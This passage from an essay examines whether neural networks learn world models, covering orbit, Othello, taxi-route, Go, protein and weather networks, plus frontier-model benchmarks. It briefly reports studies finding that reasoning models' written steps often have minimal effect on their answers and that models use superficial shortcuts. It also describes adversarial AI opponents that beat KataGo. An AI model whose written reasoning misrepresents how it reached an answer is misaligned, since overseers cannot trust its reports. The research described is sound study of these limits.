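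Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and the retraining but changed the original training. They scored the retrained networks' forces by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle. An ordinary transformer averaged 0.337, equivalent to an error of about 70 degrees. The average rose to 0.544, or about 57 degrees, when they gave positions relative to the star and also trained the network to predict how its own activations for a planet would change as the planet moved. The improvement is clear but comes from a single training run, and 57 degrees is still a large error for a task as easy as finding the direction of the star.

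Their forecasts can also become more accurate while following physical law less closely. A planet that feels only its star's pull keeps a constant angular momentum, which is why it speeds up as it approaches the star. One change to the network cut its average squared error in position by more than two-thirds but made the angular momentum of its predicted orbits drift more.

### What the orbits required

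Kepler's picture is true of the orbits in Vafa and colleagues' data. Their program did not even need to compute a force, because it found each planet's position by solving Kepler's equation:

M = E − e sin E

Here M is an angle that increases steadily with time, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that fixes the planet's place on it. Newton's mechanics implies this equation for a light planet and a heavy star. But if a world model is a simplified image of the process that produced the data, as Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define it, then a network that fits ellipses has a good world model. Real planets follow ellipses only approximately, since they also pull on one another.

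Liu and colleagues describe the Keplerian networks as "effectively memorizing the training distribution". This description seems unfair, because the networks can predict orbits that were not in their training data. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu more generously calls Kepler's picture a valid world model. People can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several different models may do equally well at a single task.

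The two pictures also overlap. From an ellipse's longest radius a and the planet's period T, we can calculate the planet's acceleration at distance r:

acceleration = 4π²a³ / (T²r²)

A network that tracks a, T and r therefore has enough information to compute the star's pull on each kilogram of the planet. Whether we say the network represents this pull depends on how complex a calculation we allow for reading the pull from the activations.

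The transformer's success is therefore good evidence that it represented the shape and timing of orbits accurately. Its predictions did not require forces, so forces were not a working posit in Kitcher's sense, and the success is weak evidence about whether the transformer represented them. The theorem about agents with many goals would not add evidence about forces either, since the world model it guarantees covers only what happens next, which the transformer already predicted very well.

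The network's success across ten million solar systems is narrower than the number suggests, because its task in each was to predict how a light body circles a heavy one. Drude's theory similarly agreed with many metals, whereas Newton's law had to fit tides and falling stones as well as orbits. Liu suggests training networks on a wider range of tasks, including chaotic motion, where continuing a curve doesn't work. For example, three stars of similar mass generally do not move on ellipses. A network that predicted their motion as well as it predicted that of planets would have to represent something about how the pull between bodies depends on distance.

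## Tests on games, maps, proteins and weather

Most of the evidence about the orbit networks came from probes, which use a simple calculation to recover a fact about the world from a network's activations. A probe can succeed even if the network's weights are random, because the network computes its activations from the input and some information about the input survives in them. Vafa and colleagues also point out that if we can read several facts from the activations, a probe can't show which of them the network uses.

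In an intervention, researchers change the activations so that a probe indicates a different fact, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as it would if that fact were true. Psillos similarly looked for the parts of a theory that its predictions depend on by asking whether a prediction still follows without a given hypothesis. An intervention is a harder test because the altered activations must produce the right new output, not just disrupt the old one.

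### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares in the order of play, without the board, the colours or the rules.

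After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. The second network's error rate was still 0.02% on games it had not seen.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" gives an error of about 47%. Probes of an untrained network had an error of about 26%, which shows how well a probe can do when the network has learned nothing. For the trained network, the error fell to 1.7%.

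These probes were small neural networks themselves. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, and another group of researchers found out why. As Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, the network sorts discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by colour. Linear probes that use these categories are right more than 99% of the time. This is a practical counterpart to Miller's problem about the weather, since the network's representation of the board looks poor or nearly perfect depending on the categories we use to describe the board.

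Li, Hopkins and colleagues also altered the network's activations in 1,000 positions until the probe's output changed for a single square, and then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.12 mistakes per position on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, with boards that cannot arise in a legal game, the average was 0.06. No game in the training data could have contained such a board, so the network was not just repeating moves that usually follow it.

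Later studies confirmed that networks recover the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the board layout from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. But the networks' calculations are messier than the rules of Othello. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This neuron deals with only a few squares in one row, whereas a person would apply one general rule to the whole board.

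Singh and colleagues looked for such local rules automatically by fitting a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron. In one layer, the questions explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of three squares. In 7.7% of cases away from the centre of the board, this almost eliminated the move that the pattern makes legal, compared with 0.8% of cases where a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore contribute to the output, but the network usually has other ways of reaching the same move.

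A collection of local rules can still give an accurate board, because Othello's board is small and always the same size. On a larger board, a general rule would still work, but rules about particular squares such as B4 and C4 would not be enough. Even on the ordinary board, the network is less reliable late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% near the end.

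The training data also matter. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared this network, which was trained on random games, with one trained on about 112,000 games by tournament players. When they replaced some of the networks' moves with other legal ones, the first network still played almost perfectly, while the second failed immediately. The tournament games were better played than the random ones but covered far fewer kinds of position.

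### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues mainly studied taxi routes. They described Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street, and represented each ride as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained one transformer on shortest routes and another on random walks, which wander before reaching the destination. Both transformers gave valid directions for 99% of new rides. The one trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route 97% of the time.

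The researchers then tested whether the directions were consistent with a single map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, they can be continued in the same ways. The network trained on random walks passed this test only half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes passed it 10% of the time. When the researchers tried to draw the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Correct routes with the same number of random mistakes added gave a much better map. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from recovering the streets of Manhattan.

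Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk network and reached the opposite conclusion. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination, but in different directions. With the taxi at one intersection, they replaced the part of the activations that encoded its position with the encoding of the other intersection. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct move for the new position. It never did so without the change, and did so in only 8% of trials when they inserted the encoding of a random intersection.

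The table combines the two studies. Vafa, Chen and colleagues measured the routes, and Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 10% of turns | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, random detours at 75% of turns | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections a simple probe identifies at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 99.6% |
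| Intersections where changing the encoded position usually works | 14.9% | 94.0% |

Probes alone could have misled us. Vafa, Chen and colleagues had used a different probe, which identified the current intersection 91% of the time even in the network trained on shortest routes. The interventions are clearer evidence, because that network mostly didn't respond to a change of position as it would if it were using a map.

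Beckmann and colleagues explained why a network with a good internal map produced such a bad one in the map-drawing test. They found that it encodes about 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so the encodings overlap. This caused little trouble on rides like those in training, which began 9 moves from their destination, but in the test the distance was typically 32 moves. On long rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakened, and an overlapping signal for another intersection sometimes took over. The network then chose a turn that was legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's true position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the distances in this test so that poor planning on long rides would not be mistaken for a bad map.

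When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal throughout each ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the test of consistent continuations rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so a weak signal doesn't explain all the failures. But the earlier test didn't reliably show whether this network had a map.

Intersections that allow the same moves also tend to have similar encodings, so if the taxi network confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. Vafa and colleagues had already found that Othello networks retrained on new tasks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. They took this as a sign that the networks had not learned the full state of the board. The taxi network shows that a network can group states this way and still have an accurate map.

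The two taxi networks had the same success rate on ordinary rides, so we could tell which of them had the map only by testing them on detours. A driver can follow the usual route without a map, but needs something like one to continue from unexpected places.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Go players try to surround territory and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Since the 2010s, the best programs have played far better than any human. They simulate possible moves and use a neural network to judge the resulting positions. Their programmers build in the rules, so a program can't be wrong about what a move does to the board, though it can misjudge who is winning.

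*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an AI opponent trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The opponent lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the threat in time, even when it examines up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to beat several superhuman programs this way without a computer's help. The opponent's strategy is otherwise weak, and amateurs can easily learn to defend against it.

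Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions with dangerous rings to the training data. The program then beat the original attacker, but a newly trained one won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, which examined about 65,000 positions per move. Another attacker won 91% of its games against an earlier version with a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for no reason.
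- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender against each other for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a transformer, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

Tseng and colleagues tested several defences, up to the KataGo of May 2024, and none withstood a newly trained attacker. Changing the type of network did not help, so they suspect the cause is self-play, in which these programs train by playing against themselves. If they are right, many of the program's successes are not independent of one another. An opponent that also misjudges rings will not deliberately exploit them, so millions of wins against such opponents are weak evidence that the program judges rings correctly.

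An attacker is useful because it searches for conditions under which a system fails, instead of sampling those in which it usually works. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks that predict moves in board games this way. One of its attackers always plays the legal move after which the network is most likely to make an illegal one. Another picks the move after which a probe's reconstruction of the board is least accurate.

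### Proteins with the binding site removed

Researchers can also alter the input in a way that should make a physical difference and see whether the output changes accordingly. AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including the small molecules that make up most drugs (King 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*).

In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems on altered proteins. One test used an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. The ATP sits in a pocket of the enzyme, where certain amino acids attract and hold it. The researchers replaced those amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the attraction. All four systems still put the ATP in its usual position. In another version, the researchers filled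 the pocket with phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid. The systems still tended to put the ATP in its old position, and in some predictions atoms overlapped.

The systems have to put the molecule somewhere, so placing it in the old pocket doesn't quite amount to predicting that it binds there. But a system that had learned what holds ATP in place would have had little reason to keep choosing the same position. More likely, the systems chose it because the altered enzyme still looked like many enzymes in the training data that do bind ATP there. Copying the position from a similar protein works well for natural proteins, because evolution tends to preserve the amino acids that matter for binding, but it is a poor way to predict what happens when a mutation changes the pocket.

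### Storms stronger than any in training

Weather networks did better in tests of this kind. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes a group of 32 networks from 2021 that predicted global weather only slightly less accurately than a leading European forecasting model. Their designers used almost no knowledge of meteorology. By 2024 other networks were outperforming the traditional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

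A network could forecast well by matching today's weather with similar days in the past. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested whether Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei, could handle situations unlike any in its training data. They started from average conditions, which never occur on a real day, and added a single disturbance. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that theory predicts. An area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic grew into a hurricane if it was strong enough. It did not when they removed all the moisture from the air, as expected, because hurricanes draw their energy from moisture. These results are good evidence that the network had learned something about how the atmosphere behaves and was not just recalling past days.

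In a 2025 study, Qiang Sun and colleagues trained several versions of another network, FourCastNet, on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones in categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the usual scale. Both were tested on category 5 storms from later years. The version trained without the stronger cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately. It forecast ordinary weather around the world about as well as the other version, so its general accuracy did not reveal the problem.

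In two further versions, the researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data for only one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions still had some success with category 5 storms in that region. The network therefore generalized to some extent from strong cyclones in one ocean to strong cyclones in another, but not from weak cyclones to strong ones.

### Unfamiliar environments and frontier models

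Each system in these tests does one kind of task. The leading general-purpose models of 2026 do many kinds, and the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests them on tasks that are new to them. It consists of small interactive environments, similar to simple video games, that come without instructions. A player has to work out what the goal is and what each action does by trying things.

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026 and reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every environment, while the best models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

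A table of memorised moves would be little use in an unfamiliar environment, so these scores are strong evidence that such systems can work out the rules of a small new world. They don't show what form this knowledge takes. A system might track the rules in its activations, or write a program that simulates the environment and use it to plan. *CivWorldBench* (2026) cites work by Sergey Rodionov on such executable world models for ARC-AGI-3. A written program is much more like a textbook theory than a network's weights are, because people can read it and test each line. The difference between 70.3% and 100% shows that the score depends on the set-up as well as the model.

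Other new tests measure how well a language model simulates an environment. *GlobeBench* (2026) does this for text-based environments, and CivWorldBench for structured worlds with several agents. In these tests, "world model" means a system that predicts what happens next. The orbit transformer was a very good world model in that sense, but researchers still disagree about what it had learned.

To find out more, someone would have to probe the models and intervene on them, but their inner workings are trade secrets, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* notes. The article describes research on the text that reasoning models write before they answer, which may not show how they reached the answer. In 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, studied leading models whose weights are public and found that 30% to 60%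 of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Another study, by Melanie Mitchell and colleagues, found that reasoning models could do well on visual puzzles by using superficial shortcuts. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that such findings may not apply to the newest models. Even so, solving a new puzzle correctly does not prove that a model found the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind.

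### What kind of failure it was

Some of these systems were wrong about their target. The taxi network trained on shortest routes had learned which turns usually lead to a destination, but it had no usable map of most of the city. The protein systems appear to have learned where molecules usually sit, but not what holds them there. In both cases, success was evidence that the system had learned these patterns, but not that it had learned what a user might have assumed.

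Other systems were accurate only within the range of their training. The random-walk taxi network had a good map but tended to lose track of its location on unusually long rides, and the version of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones forecast only ordinary weather well. KataGo, by contrast, can fail in an ordinary game on an ordinary board. It evaluates most positions better than any human but evaluates one kind of position worse than an amateur.

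These failures can look the same in a model's output. Both taxi networks sometimes sent a taxi down a street that did not exist, and only interventions showed that one of them had an accurate map. The distinction matters for fixing the problem. Training on strong cyclones from other oceans helped FourCastNet forecast them in an ocean where it had seen none, which suggests that wider training data can extend a model's range. KataGo's developer added examples of the positions that the program misjudged to its training data, but new attackers still found variations that it got wrong.
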